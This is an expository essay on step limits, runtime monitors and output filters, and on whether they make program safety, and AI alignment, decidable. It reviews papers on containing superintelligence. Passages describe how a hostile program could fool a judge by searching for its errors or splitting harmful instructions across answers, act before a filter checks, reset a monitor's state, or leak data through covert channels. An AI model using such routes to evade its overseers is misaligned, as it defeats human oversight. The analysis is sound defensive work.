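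When we don't know how the running time varies, doubling the cutoff after each failure can make the average total time infinite. This happens in Ashur and Har-Peled's example, where the cutoffs are 1, 2, 4, 8 and more seconds, because each attempt is allowed twice as long as the one before but has only a 1% chance of succeeding. There is an 82% chance that the first 20 attempts all fail, which takes 12 days.

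Michael Luby, Alistair Sinclair and David Zuckerman published a much better schedule in 1993. Its cutoffs are

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

Each extension of the sequence repeats everything so far and then adds the next power of two. The first seven cutoffs include four of length 1, two of length 2 and one of length 4, so each length gets 4 seconds in total. At the end of each block, every length tried so far has had an equal share of the time, including one close to the best cutoff. If the best fixed cutoff takes M seconds on average, the schedule spends roughly M seconds on each of about log M lengths, so its total time is proportional to M log M. Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman proved that no schedule can do better than this in general by more than a constant factor. For the program with a 1% chance of finishing, the first 100 attempts take at most 280 seconds.

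Ashur and Har-Peled found that choosing each cutoff at random works about as well. The probability of choosing t seconds is 6/(π²t²), which is about 61% for one second and 15% for two. They also suggest suspending a run at its cutoff instead of ending it, so a later attempt with a higher cutoff can resume it.

Programs that solve logic puzzles and scheduling problems use restarts, and *Faster Motion Planning via Restarts* (2025) applies them to planning movements. But *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023) points out that the logarithmic factor can make restarts slower than letting the program run, for example if the program always takes the same time.

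With Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman's schedule, each run is sure to stop, and the whole process finishes with probability 1 if a fresh run has any chance of finishing. But no number of steps is certain to be enough, since a series of failures can be arbitrarily long.

### Limiting both length and time

Hutter also used step limits to define a theoretical agent, AIXItl, which is a computable version of AIXI. AIXI is an idealised agent that chooses actions by considering every computable environment it might be in, which no real computer could do. AIXItl considers only programs up to l bits long and gives each of them at most t steps per decision. Each program proposes an action and estimates the resulting reward. AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate among programs that have been proved never to overestimate.

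AIXItl runs about 2ˡ programs for up to t steps each, so each decision takes on the order of t × 2ˡ steps, as Hutter notes. With l = 100 and t = 1 million, that is about 10³⁶. Once the initial search for proofs is over, every decision is guaranteed to finish within a number of steps we can calculate in advance. Hutter shows that AIXItl does at least as well as any other agent with the same limits on length and time, but a much better program might be one bit too long or need one step too many.

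## Does a step limit make it decidable whether a program is safe?

A step limit lets us run an untrusted program without knowing whether it would ever stop. It might also help us check in advance whether the program is safe, because the usual proof that no checker can recognise every harmful program relies on programs that may run forever. Researchers have debated this mainly in papers about AI.

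### The harming problem

Alfonseca and colleagues ask whether an algorithm could take any program and its input and determine whether running the program would harm people. They call this the *harming problem*. To prove it undecidable, they use a program with two parts:

```
HaltHarm(M, I):
    run the Turing machine M on input I
    run HarmHumans()
```

HarmHumans can be any routine that harms people and then finishes. Running M harms nobody, because a Turing machine only writes on its own tape. HaltHarm therefore harms people exactly when M halts on I, so a checker that solved the harming problem would also solve the halting problem.

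Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to superintelligence, a hypothetical AI far more capable than any person. They define containing such a machine as blocking it when it would do harm and allowing it otherwise. They assume that the machine can simulate any Turing machine on any input, and conclude that no algorithm can contain it in every case.

By this definition, a controller fails if it blocks something harmless. A controller that is allowed to block some harmless programs is much easier to build. If programs can do harm only by calling HarmHumans directly, we can refuse every program whose text contains that call. This blocks HaltHarm even when it would do no harm because M runs forever. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) shows that some such mistakes are unavoidable. Given any checker that never accepts a harmful program, we can write a program that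 runs the checker on itself, does harm if the checker accepts it, and otherwise does nothing. The checker can't accept this program, because the program would then do harm, so the program is harmless but never approved.

### Arbitrary programs and particular ones

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge accepts the proof in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (February 2021), but denies that the proof makes work on AI safety pointless. No procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, yet we can still prove Pythagoras's theorem. Similarly, engineers regularly work out what a particular program will do, although no method works for all programs.

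However, HaltHarm is a particular program, only two lines long, and no algorithm can decide for all its inputs whether it does harm. Choosing one program to study is not enough if that program will run any other program it is given. CSER's better answer is that engineers could build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. Alfonseca and colleagues had argued against relying on such restrictions, because they think a machine that helps with epidemics or climate change would need an unrestricted programming language and the state of the world as its input. CSER responds that the problems people want to solve are not arbitrary. A person with pencil and paper could also work through any program, but people choose which ones for a reason.

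Even a program with no input can be hard to judge. Pérez-Acle describes one that checks the even numbers from 4 up, looking for one that is not the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden if it finds one. This program is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture, an open problem, is true. But when Pérez-Acle ran it for a million steps, it tested every even number up to about two million and found no exception. Under a limit of a million steps, the program is therefore harmless whether or not the conjecture is true.

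### Machines that always halt

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024), Melo, Máximo and colleagues proposed building AI systems that always stop. They published a longer version in *Scientific Reports* as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025). Both versions assume a *judge*, a program J that takes an input and an output and returns True if the output is acceptable. A system is aligned, in this sense, if J accepts its output on every input.

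Melo and colleagues agree that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. But a neural network with a fixed number of layers does a fixed amount of arithmetic and always finishes. If its input is L bits long, there are 2ᴸ possible inputs, and we can try them all. They call the question of whether such a network is safe "decidable, though intractable".

Loops can remove this guarantee. A language model writes text piece by piece until it produces an end marker, which might never come, so developers cap the number of pieces. An AI agent calls the model repeatedly, which adds another loop that might not end. Melo and colleagues suggest a global execution counter, which is a step limit on the whole agent.

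They also suggest giving the system a penalty that grows with running time until it outweighs any possible reward. This is weaker than a counter enforced by a wrapper, which would stop the system whatever it pursued. The penalty works only if the system pursues the reward its developers specified, and their paper is motivated by the worry that it might not.

From all this, Melo and colleagues conclude that making it decidable whether a system halts also makes its other non-trivial properties decidable, including alignment.

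Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, objects that restricting AI to finite machines that halt moves the difficulty without removing it. The paper treats AGI as a system that can carry out any computation and rewrite itself without restriction. It argues that a useful guarantee would have to cover every finite configuration such a system might take, and that no algorithm can tell in advance whether a safe system will remain safe after rewriting itself.

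To see who is right, we need to work out exactly which questions a step limit makes decidable.

### A constant limit makes the question decidable

Suppose the step limit T is the same for every input. A Turing machine reads one square per step, so an untrusted program p can read at most T symbols before the wrapper W stops it. If two inputs have the same first T symbols, p does the same thing on both.

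We can therefore learn everything p does under the limit by running W(p, x, T) on every input x of up to T symbols. If the inputs consist of 0s and 1s, there are fewer than 2ᵀ⁺¹ of them. Each run ends, and we can put the results in a finite table.

The table shows, for example, whether p ever prints a customer's password or returns TIMEOUT. We can also check whether the output depends on a secret bit by comparing rows that differ only in that bit. If W also records p's actions, we can answer the same kinds of questions about them.

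A program on an ordinary computer can jump to any part of its input, but each instruction reads only a limited number of bits. A quicker method is therefore to follow the program and split into two cases only when it reads a new bit. If no run reads more than 20 bits, there are at most about a million cases, however long the input is. Brossard (2026) notes in *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* that limiting a program's steps and states makes its behaviour decidable by exhaustive enumeration. *Bounded model checking*, which looks for errors in all runs up to a chosen length, relies on this.

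A step limit also makes it decidable whether HaltHarm is safe. Under a limit of T steps, HaltHarm does harm only if M halts early enough to leave time for HarmHumans. We can check whether this happens by simulating HaltHarm for T steps without letting it affect anything outside the simulation.

This doesn't contradict Rice's theorem, because the table describes only what p does under the limit, not what it would do without one. If the host later raises the limit from one million steps to two million, p may do something in the second million that the check didn't cover.

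The table's inputs also have to include everything p might receive while running, such as the contents of any web pages it can request. The table lists only what p does, not the consequences. In the proof about HaltHarm, harm is a named routine, but a real program might send an email, and whether that harms anyone could depend on who reads it.

### Checking every input takes too long

Suppose p reads 64 bits, enough for eight characters of plain text, and has a limit of a million steps. There are 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, so checking them all could take about 1.8 × 10²⁵ steps. At a billion steps a second, that is roughly 585 million years. A million computers would still need 585 years, and each extra bit of input doubles the time. Melo and colleagues give 2⁸⁰ steps as an example of a tractable amount, and this check could take about 15 times as many.

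A checker that examines p's code can often do much better than trying every input. If programs can reach the network only through one kind of instruction and p contains none, the checker can establish that p will never send data over the network without trying any inputs. But such shortcuts don't work for every program. For example, p might treat its input as a proposed solution to a logic puzzle and misbehave only if the solution is correct. Checking whether p can misbehave then requires determining whether the puzzle has a solution, and every known method that works for all puzzles takes exponential time in the worst case.

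Even with only one input, checking can be slow if the step limit is high. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right must, for some programs, take about as long as running the program up to its limit. The proof uses a program that does the opposite of what the checker predicts, like the program q we used against the fast checker F.

Pérez-Acle also built such programs for eight simple checkers, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. One checker ran the program for the whole limit and was right every time. The other seven were wrong every time about the programs built to defeat them. One of those seven checkers ran the program for half the limit, and another searched the program's text for the forbidden instruction.

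Programs are much easier to check when nobody designed them to fool the checker. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs and found that about 1.6% of those that could be classified did something forbidden. Running each program for 128 steps caught all of the forbidden behavior in that group. But the programs had at most 24 instructions, the test used only one input, and someone trying to get a harmful program past a checker would not write it at random.

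A real computer has finite memory, so in theory these questions are decidable even without a step limit. A machine with m bits of memory has 2ᵐ possible states. If it runs for more than 2ᵐ steps without new input, it must return to an earlier state and repeat itself. But with one kilobyte of memory, 2ᵐ is more than 10²⁴⁶⁶, so this bound is too large to use in practice.

### A limit that grows with the input

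Some hosts allow more steps for larger inputs, as Shopify does for larger carts. If inputs can be any size, it is again undecidable whether a program is safe on all of them, even though every run stops.

Rice's theorem doesn't directly imply that safety is undecidable under a step limit, because it covers all programs, including those that run forever. When every program stops, some non-trivial properties are decidable. For instance, we can find out whether a program prints 0 on input 5 by running it on 5.

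In *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions*, Hoyrup (2015) works out which properties are decidable for classes of programs that always stop, such as polynomial-time programs. Some of these properties concern infinitely many outputs. For example, suppose we number the programs in such a class and ask about program i whether, for every n, some program numbered n or lower gives the same first n outputs. Program i itself meets this condition when n is at least i, so we need to check only the values of n below i.

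Whether a program ever misbehaves is different. To prove it undecidable, let M be any Turing machine that starts on a blank tape. We can write out a run of M as a series of snapshots, each showing the tape, the position of the reading head and M's current state. Now write a program p_M that takes a text as its input and does this:

1. Check that the first snapshot shows M at the start of its run.
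2. Check that each later snapshot follows from the one before it by one of M's moves.
3. Check that M has stopped in the last snapshot.
4. If every check succeeds, misbehave. Otherwise, print "OK".

p_M never runs M. It only compares snapshots that somebody else has written down, so it stops on every input, after a number of moves at most proportional to n² for an input of n symbols. If M halts, then a list of the snapshots from its run is an input that makes p_M misbehave. If M never halts, there is no such list, and p_M prints "OK" on every input. So if we could decide whether p_M ever misbehaves, we could decide whether M halts.

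A step limit that is a large enough multiple of n² will never cut p_M off. The question is also undecidable for any other limit that grows without bound, however slowly. We can put an end marker after the last snapshot and have p_M ignore everything after it. An attacker can then pad the input after the marker until the step limit is high enough for p_M to finish.

If M is the five-state machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps, p_M misbehaves only when its input lists more than 47 million snapshots, so someone who tested every input of up to 47 million symbols would find nothing wrong. If M is Antihydra, nobody knows whether p_M can misbehave.

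As with the earlier search for a high enough step limit, trying longer and longer inputs will eventually find misbehaviour if there is any, but it can never show that p_M is harmless.

If the host also caps the size of the input, there are finitely many cases again, and a table can cover them all.

### Which of Melo and colleagues' claims hold?

Their claim about neural networks is correct. Because the input has a fixed size and the network does a fixed amount of work, alignment with a given judge is decidable. The figures above support their warning that checking every input is intractable. The claim also holds for an agent with a global counter whose limit is the same for every run, because the agent can take in only a limited amount of information before it stops.

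Their general claim, that guaranteeing halting makes other properties decidable, is false. The program p_M always halts, but no algorithm can decide for every M whether p_M ever misbehaves. The claim is true if the input has a maximum size, which they assume in the neural network example but not when they state their conclusion. They also say that halting does not itself make a system aligned, and that decidability is only a starting point for checking alignment.

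### Does Trakhtenbrot's theorem apply to one machine?

Gumbau Mezquita's first argument uses a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. The theorem is about *finite structures*, finite collections of objects with relations between them, such as towns and the roads that connect them. The sentence "every town has a road to some other town" is true in some of these structures and false in others. It is a sentence of first-order logic, which builds sentences from relations and phrases such as "for every object" and "there is an object". Trakhtenbrot proved that no algorithm can list exactly the first-order sentences that are true in every finite structure.

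The proof is closely related to the one about p_M. For any Turing machine M, we can write a sentence that describes a complete halting run of M. The sentence is true in some finite structure, whose objects represent moments in time and squares on the tape, exactly when M halts. A halting run can have any length, so we would have to consider structures of every size.

A single system with a constant step limit and a maximum input size is one finite structure, so Trakhtenbrot's theorem does not make questions about it undecidable. Gumbau Mezquita concedes that exhaustive search can certify safety for any one fixed structure, and correctly adds that this search can require an extremely large amount of computation.

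The remaining objection is that a guarantee for an AGI must cover whatever configuration it turns itself into next. This matters if the system can acquire more memory or a higher step limit, because there is a largest size to check only if the host keeps both fixed.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

For the second argument, Gumbau Mezquita considers a rule that turns each program into its successor. The paper uses Rice's theorem to prove that, for certain rules, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it and its successor have the same status (both safe or both unsafe). It then concludes that, under any such rule, we can't decide whether the successor will be safe even if we know that the program is.

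This conclusion doesn't follow. In the paper's example, a program counts as safe if it gives an output for every input. The rule produces successors that can give an output only for input 0, so we know in advance that none of them will be safe. The proof shows that the safety of the present program is undecidable in this example, but the conclusion assumes we already know whether that program is safe.

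The conclusion is true for some other rules. Suppose a program counts as safe if it prints 0 on input 0. Suppose also that the rule produces a successor that prints 0 on input 0 if the present program stops on input 1, and that runs forever otherwise. A safe program may or may not stop on input 1, so to predict whether its successor is safe we would have to solve the halting problem.

These arguments are about programs without a step limit. A program that rewrites itself inside W still uses up steps, and a constant limit on the whole process leaves only finitely many cases to check.

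The limit has to cover all the versions together. If the host gave each new version a fresh limit of 1,000 steps, each version could carry out one move of a Turing machine M, save the result and start the next version. Every version would finish within its limit, but the series would end only if M halted. An agent that calls a language model in a loop can get around per-call limits in the same way, so Melo and colleagues' counter has to be global.

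Gumbau Mezquita also accepts that the theorem may not apply to a system that can modify itself only in a few permitted ways, though such a system loses some of its ability to improve.

### Checking the output instead of the program

We can avoid having to predict what p will do by running it and checking its output before anyone uses it. Melo and colleagues propose a filter that does this. With a step limit added, it looks like this:

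```
Filter(p, x):
    run W(p, x, T) and call the result o
    if o is not TIMEOUT and J(x, o) is True, return o
    otherwise, return a default output that J accepts
```

J accepts every output that leaves the filter, whatever p is. Each output is either one that J has checked and accepted or the default, which we chose because J accepts it. Like the step limit, the filter enforces a requirement without anyone deciding whether p would have met it on its own. It needs only one run of p and one run of J for each input actually used, whereas checking p in advance could take 2⁶⁴ runs.

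Melo and colleagues give the example of a program that takes a picture as input and returns the probability that it shows a cat. If the program might return 1.3, we can add a step that replaces any number above 1 with 1 and any number below 0 with 0. We then know the result will be between 0 and 1 without studying the program, although the probability may still be wrong.

J also needs a step limit to ensure that it finishes, and the filter should treat a timeout by J as a rejection. We also need a suitable default for every input. If J rejects everything p produces, users will get only defaults, which are acceptable but probably useless.

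Checking every output is more reliable than testing p on a sample of inputs. Gumbau Mezquita proves that if a verifier checks only a finite set of inputs chosen in advance, some program behaves well on all of them and badly on others. A filter avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on p behaving the same way on different inputs.

But the protection now depends on J. If J accepts every output, the proof still holds, but harmful outputs get through. Melo and colleagues say that the main difficulty in practice is defining the judge. They compare their filter to Constitutional Classifiers, which are trained to detect and block harmful outputs from AI models. A trained judge can be useful, but there is no proof that it will recognise every harmful output.

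J's task may be as hard as the one we were trying to avoid. If p outputs another program, J has to determine whether that program is harmful, which is the harming problem again. J could reject every program it can't verify, or the host could run the new program under a limit and filter its output as well. A series of outputs can also be harmful even if each one is acceptable by itself. For example, instructions for making a poison could be split across ten answers. J needs to see the earlier outputs to catch this.

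A hostile program may also search for J's mistakes. Suppose J wrongly accepts one harmful output in a million and takes 1,000 steps to judge each one. If p contains a copy of J and has a limit of a billion steps, it can try nearly a million harmful outputs in one run. If J's mistakes are scattered at random, p has about a 63% chance of finding one that J accepts. A lower step limit would leave p less time to search, but also less for useful work.

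Finally, the filter examines p's output only after p has finished. If p can delete files or send messages while running, it may do harm before J has any output to check. The filter therefore works only if the host prevents p from affecting anything outside until J has checked the output.

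## Which kinds of bad behaviour can stopping a program prevent?

Suppose an untrusted program deletes a file at step 12 and finishes at step 13. A step limit of one million never takes effect, and a filter that checks the output runs only after the file is gone. To prevent the deletion, a monitor has to stop the program after step 11. It can do so because the deletion is a single action that it can recognise before it happens. Some other kinds of bad behaviour include no action that a monitor can recognise in advance, so stopping the program cannot prevent them.

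### Safety and liveness, defined

A trace is finite if the program stops and infinite if it does not. A *property* is a set of traces, namely those that meet some requirement, and a program has the property if every trace it can produce is in the set. Leslie Lamport described safety and liveness informally in 1977, and Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave liveness a formal definition to set beside the one for safety. They wrote a finished run as an infinite one that repeats its last state, but we can allow finite traces instead:

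- P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can bring back into P.
- P is a liveness property if every finite trace has a continuation that is in P.

Adding nothing counts as a continuation. In symbols, where σ[..i] is the first i steps of the trace σ:

- safety: if σ ∉ P, there is an i such that σ[..i]τ ∉ P for every τ;
- liveness: for every finite trace α there is a τ such that ατ ∈ P.

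"Never delete a file" is a safety property. Once a trace contains a deletion, later steps cannot remove it from the trace, even if they restore the file from a backup. "Every request eventually receives a reply" is a liveness property, because a trace with outstanding requests can always be continued so that all the replies arrive.

Many requirements are neither safety nor liveness properties. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (*Edit Automata*, 2003) give the example of a program that must release any resource within ten steps of taking it. A run that ends eight steps after taking a resource, without releasing it, breaks the rule. But it could have continued and released the resource at the ninth step, so the rule is not a safety property. After eleven steps without a release, no continuation can satisfy the rule, so it is not a liveness property either. The rule combines a safety property (never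 hold a resource for more than ten steps) with a liveness property (release it eventually).

Alpern and Schneider proved that every property P is the intersection of a safety property S and a liveness property L. S is the set of traces whose finite beginnings can all be continued into P, and L is the set of traces that are in P or outside S. The traces in both S and L are exactly those in P. S is a safety property because any trace outside S has a finite beginning that cannot be continued into P, so all continuations of that beginning are outside S too. L is a liveness property because any finite trace either has a continuation in P or has only continuations outside S, and L contains both kinds.

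### Stopping eventually and stopping within T steps

"The program eventually stops" is a liveness property, because any finite trace could end at its current step. Only infinite traces violate it, so someone watching a run can never observe a violation.

"The program stops within T steps" is a safety property, because the first T + 1 steps of any trace that breaks it are enough to show the violation. A counter can enforce this property by allowing T steps and refusing the next one.

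A program that stops within T steps also stops eventually, so the counter also gives us the liveness property. But the counter enforces a stricter rule, which also excludes runs that would have finished at step T + 1. Schneider makes the general point in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a mechanism that enforces a stricter policy also enforces any policy that follows from it, but may forbid runs that the original policy allowed. In the extreme case, a policy that permits no runs implies every other policy.

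This method does not work for every liveness property. We could replace "every request eventually receives a reply" with "no request waits more than 100 steps", and a monitor could enforce that by stopping the program once a request has waited 100 steps. But that request would still have no reply. In a similar example from Schneider, a monitor can prevent the program of a seller who has been paid from doing anything except deliver the goods, but it can't prevent the program from halting. Stopping a program achieves what a liveness property demands only when the property demands that the program stop.

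### Schneider's three conditions

Schneider asked which policies a monitor can enforce if it observes a program's steps and can intervene only by ending the program before a forbidden step. Firewalls, operating system access checks and the wrapper all work this way. The monitor's decision can depend on what the program has done and is about to do, but not on what it would do later or would have done with other inputs.

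Schneider defines a security policy very broadly, as any rule that accepts or rejects the whole set of runs a program could have. For a monitor to enforce a policy, three conditions must hold:

1. The policy judges each run by itself. It accepts a set of runs exactly when it accepts every run in the set.
2. If the policy rejects a finite run, it rejects every continuation of that run. A monitor cannot let a bad stretch pass in the hope that later steps will put it right, because the program might end first.
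3. If the policy rejects a run, it already rejects some finite beginning of it. Otherwise the monitor would never have a reason to act.

Any policy that meets all three requirements is a safety property, so a monitor of this kind can enforce only safety properties, but it cannot enforce all of them. For example, a program would break the rule "never send anyone a program that would run forever" at one definite step, but to recognise the violation the monitor would have to solve the halting problem. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) proves that a monitor that can only stop a program, and must leave permitted runs unchanged, can enforce exactly those safety properties that permit the empty trace and for which an algorithm can check any finite trace. Requiring that the empty trace be permitted excludes only one rule, which every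 program breaks before it has done anything.

Schneider describes these monitors as automata, machines that move between states as the program takes steps. An automaton for "never send a message after reading a file" has two states. It starts in the first and moves to the second when the program reads a file. The second state has no rule for sending, so the monitor ends the program if it tries to send a message. A step limit is also an automaton, with T + 1 states in a row. Each step of the program moves it to the next state, and the last state has no rule for any further step, so the monitor ends the program if it tries to take one.

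### What a bare cutoff can enforce

A *bare cutoff* is a wrapper that only counts a program's steps and stops it after T. It enforces a policy on all programs if and only if no run of T steps or fewer can break the policy.

If no run of T or fewer steps can break the policy, then a program stopped after at most T steps cannot break it.

For the other direction, suppose that some program has a run of T steps or fewer that breaks the policy. Given the same input, the program produces the same run under the cutoff, because it finishes before the wrapper would stop it. The cutoff therefore does not enforce the policy on that program.

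Lowering the limit from one million steps to 11 would stop the program that deletes a file at step 12, but another program could delete the file at step 1. If a single step can delete a file, a step limit alone protects the file from every program only if the limit is zero.

A step limit alone can cap quantities, such as how much a program writes. If each step can write at most eight bytes, a program limited to a million steps can write at most eight million bytes. A step limit cannot guarantee that a program never gets into a locked account, even if there are 10¹² possible passwords and each guess takes a step, because the program might have the right password written into it. If the program's author knows nothing about the password, the program has at most a one-in-a-million chance of finding it within a million steps, which may be good enough in practice.

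Ligatti and colleagues set two standards for a monitor. It should be *sound*, meaning every run it lets through obeys the policy, and *transparent*, meaning it doesn't change the effect of a run that would have obeyed the policy. If transparency means leaving such runs exactly as they are, a bare cutoff meets both standards for only one policy, "take at most T steps". Soundness requires the policy to permit every run of up to T steps, and transparency requires it to forbid every longer run, since the cutoff shortens them all.

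### Checking every action

To protect the file, we can have the wrapper inspect each step before carrying it out:

```
Watch(p, x, T):
    load p and x, set counter to T and state to START
    while counter > 0:
        find the next step of p, without carrying it out
        if the policy forbids that step in this state, return STOPPED
        carry out the step and update state
        lower counter by 1
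        if p has finished, return its output
    return TIMEOUT
```

With the policy "never delete a file", this monitor runs the first 11 steps of our program and then returns STOPPED. The file survives whether a program tries to delete it at step 1 or step 999,999. The step limit now only has to ensure that the run ends, so we can choose it without considering how quickly a program could do damage.

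The monitor also avoids the harming problem. It doesn't need to predict whether HaltHarm, the program from the previous section, will ever call its harmful routine, because it can let HaltHarm run and refuse that call if the program makes it.

Schneider notes that monitors of this kind combine easily. If one enforces a step limit, another protects files and a third restricts messages, running all three together enforces all three policies. A programmer can write and check each monitor separately.

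Inspecting every instruction could be very slow, but a monitor can skip any step that would not change its state. Often the untrusted program can affect the outside world only through *host calls*, which are requests for the host to do something, such as write a file. A monitor for a policy about files then needs to examine only those calls. The step counter must still count every step between them.

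### What the monitor depends on

Schneider's result assumes that every relevant action passes through the monitor, which is hard to arrange. A monitor that forbids the delete command does not stop a program from destroying a file by overwriting it with zeros. Schneider gives the example of a rule against sending messages. There may be many ways to send one, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target," and whoever writes the policy has to find them all. A program could also write a harmful script for another program to run later, and the first program's trace may show only an ordinary file being saved.

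The program must also be unable to alter the monitor's state. Otherwise, in the example about reading and sending, it could read a file, reset the monitor to its first state, and then send any data. We needed the same assumption for the counter.

The monitor also needs enough memory. Some safety properties depend on the whole history of the run. Schneider's example is the rule that a variable must always equal the sum of all its earlier values, which may require a monitor to store an ever larger number. Schneider does not expect this to matter for real security policies, which need only modest amounts of memory. A step limit reduces the concern further, since the history can't exceed T steps.

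Finally, the monitor must be able to prevent the next event by stopping the program. It can prevent the program's own actions this way, but not the passage of time.

### Why seconds differ from steps

Schneider considers a rule, taken from the work of Virgil Gligor, that nobody should wait more than a certain number of seconds for a shared resource. This is a safety property, because there is a definite moment at which the wait becomes too long. But a monitor cannot enforce it by stopping programs. If somebody has waited for the maximum time and still doesn't have the resource, the wait will exceed the limit even if the monitor stops every program, because time continues to pass.

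The rule becomes enforceable if we change "seconds" to "execution steps". Once the monitor stops the system, there are no more steps, so the number of steps that anyone has waited cannot rise above the maximum, though the person may still be waiting. For some policies, the monitor could block a forbidden action and let the program try something else. Under a step limit, it has to stop the system because any replacement action would also be a step.

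*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé et al., 2012) divides the actions in a trace into *controllable* and *observable* ones. A monitor can prevent a controllable action by stopping the system before it happens, but can only watch an observable one, such as a tick of the clock.

They compare two policies:

- After a failure, nobody may log in for at least three units of time.
- After a request, a delivery must follow within three units of time, unless the system stops in the meantime.

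A monitor can enforce the first rule. When it detects a failure, it counts ticks and blocks any login until enough ticks have passed. It can't control failures or ticks, but only a login can break the rule, and it can control logins.

The second policy is also a safety property in the ordinary sense, but no monitor of this kind can enforce it. Basin and colleagues define enforcement in terms of an algorithm that receives the trace so far and the next action, and must always answer "accept" or "reject". It must accept the empty trace. It must also accept every action that is only observable and follows an acceptable trace, since rejecting one would have no effect. The traces that it accepts at every step must be exactly those that the policy permits. The policy permits a request followed by three ticks, because the delivery could still come in time, so the algorithm must accept that trace.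 It must then accept a fourth tick, because ticks are only observable. But a request followed by four ticks and no delivery breaks the policy, so no such algorithm exists.

Basin and colleagues adjust the definition of a safety property accordingly, requiring every violation to show in a finite beginning that does not end with an observable action. They also study how hard it is to decide whether a policy is enforceable. If a finite automaton can describe the policy, the problem is decidable, but it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. It is undecidable for policies described by context-free grammars, which can express, for example, correctly nested brackets.

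The Go Playground's five-second limit could be read as either kind of rule. If it means that the program takes no action after five seconds, it is like the login rule, and a monitor with access to the clock can enforce it. A requirement that the user receive the program's output within five seconds is like the delivery rule, and stopping the program cannot enforce it because that does not produce the output. With a step limit, the ticks are the program's own steps, so they are controllable.

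### Monitors that hold back or add actions

The monitors described so far can only allow an action or end the program. In their 2003 paper, Ligatti and colleagues also studied monitors that can suppress an action and let the program continue, monitors that can insert actions of their own, and *edit automata*, which can do both. If an error message would not be enough, an edit automaton could meet the delivery deadline by inserting a delivery at the third tick, provided it has something to deliver.

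The main advantage of an edit automaton is that it can delay deciding whether to allow an action. It reports each action to the program as successful but holds it in a list, and carries out the whole list once it forms a sequence that the policy permits. Suppose the policy is that a program that does anything must eventually write an entry in an audit log. If the program tries to send three messages and then write the entry, the automaton holds the messages until the program reaches the entry, then carries out all four actions. If the program never tries to write the entry, no messages are sent. This policy is a liveness property, so a monitor that could only stop the program could not enforce it.

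Ligatti and colleagues showed in a 2005 paper that an edit automaton can enforce any *renewal property*, as long as an algorithm can check finite traces and the policy permits the empty trace. In a renewal property, an infinite trace is acceptable exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are acceptable. On an acceptable infinite trace, the automaton therefore keeps reaching points where it can release the actions it has held back. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are some liveness properties.

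Even an edit automaton, the stronger monitor, cannot enforce the property "eventually stops", which would mean making every program stop while leaving alone all those that would have stopped anyway. An infinite run violates this property, but every finite beginning of it is acceptable because the program might have stopped there. The automaton has to release each action as it comes, in case the program is about to finish, so it releases the entire infinite run.

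Another exception is the rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens. A program could open files 1 and 2, close 1, open 3, close 2, open 4, close 3 and so on. It eventually closes each file, but after the first step some file is always open. An automaton that waited until all the files were closed would never release anything.

A step limit removes these exceptions. Ligatti and colleagues point out that if there are no infinite runs, every property is a renewal property. Under a limit of T steps, an edit automaton can therefore hold back all of a program's actions until the program finishes or times out, check the complete trace, and release the actions only if the trace satisfies the policy. This extends the previous section's filter from the program's output to everything it does. It can enforce any policy for which compliance depends on each run alone, provided that an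 algorithm can check whether a finite trace complies and that doing nothing is acceptable.

This technique works only if the monitor can convincingly simulate an action. A monitor can simulate deleting a file by hiding it from the program. It can't simulate sending an email if the program then waits for a reply, because the recipient has to get the email before replying. Actions whose effect depends on when they happen cause a similar problem.

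In *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control*, Khoury and Hallé (2018) sort actions into four groups by whether a monitor can insert them, suppress them, do both or do neither. A monitor can usually block an email but may be unable to write one for the program, for instance if it lacks a secret key. It can insert a delay but cannot remove one that has already happened. An edit automaton has its full power only over actions it can both insert and suppress.

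### Secrets and sets of runs

Schneider's first condition, that a policy must allow or forbid each run based on that run alone, excludes *information flow* policies, which restrict what somebody can learn about a secret by observing a program. If a program prints 7, we can't tell from the trace alone whether it has revealed anything about the secret, because that depends on what it would have printed if the secret had been different.

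Suppose the secret is 0 or 1, and a program ignores it and prints 0 or 1 at random. The four possible traces cover every combination of secret and output, so somebody who sees the output learns nothing about the secret. Now suppose a monitor stops the program whenever it is about to print a digit that differs from the secret. Any digit that appears is then the secret. The monitor has created a leak even though it only cut runs short, which can never break a safety property.

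Monitors can still protect secrets by enforcing a stricter rule. For example, the rule "never send a message after reading a file" prevents a program from sending anyone the contents of a file it has read. But this rule covers only messages, and it also stops harmless programs, such as one that reads its settings and then sends an unrelated message.

In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asks how to prevent a program from leaking its user's data by any route. A customer runs a service that somebody else wrote, such as a tax calculator, and has to give it private information. Lampson observes that wrong answers at least give the customer evidence of the fault, whereas a leak usually leaves no sign.

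Some routes are obvious, such as writing the data to a file that the service's owner can read, or sending a message. Others use things that nobody intended for communication, which Lampson calls *covert channels*. For instance, the service can vary the load on the machine by switching between calculation and disk access, and another program can measure the effect. The signal may be faint and noisy, but Lampson notes that a suitable code can still carry the data reliably, if slowly. The service can also leak data through the bill, by encoding it in the amount of computing time used, if its owner sees that amount for each customer.

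### How much a program can reveal by stopping

A program run under a step limit can signal information to an observer who can see how many steps it used. If the limit is T steps, the program can finish after any number of steps from 1 to T, or it can time out. These T + 1 possible outcomes let a single run signal up to log₂(T + 1) bits, or about 20 bits for a limit of one million.

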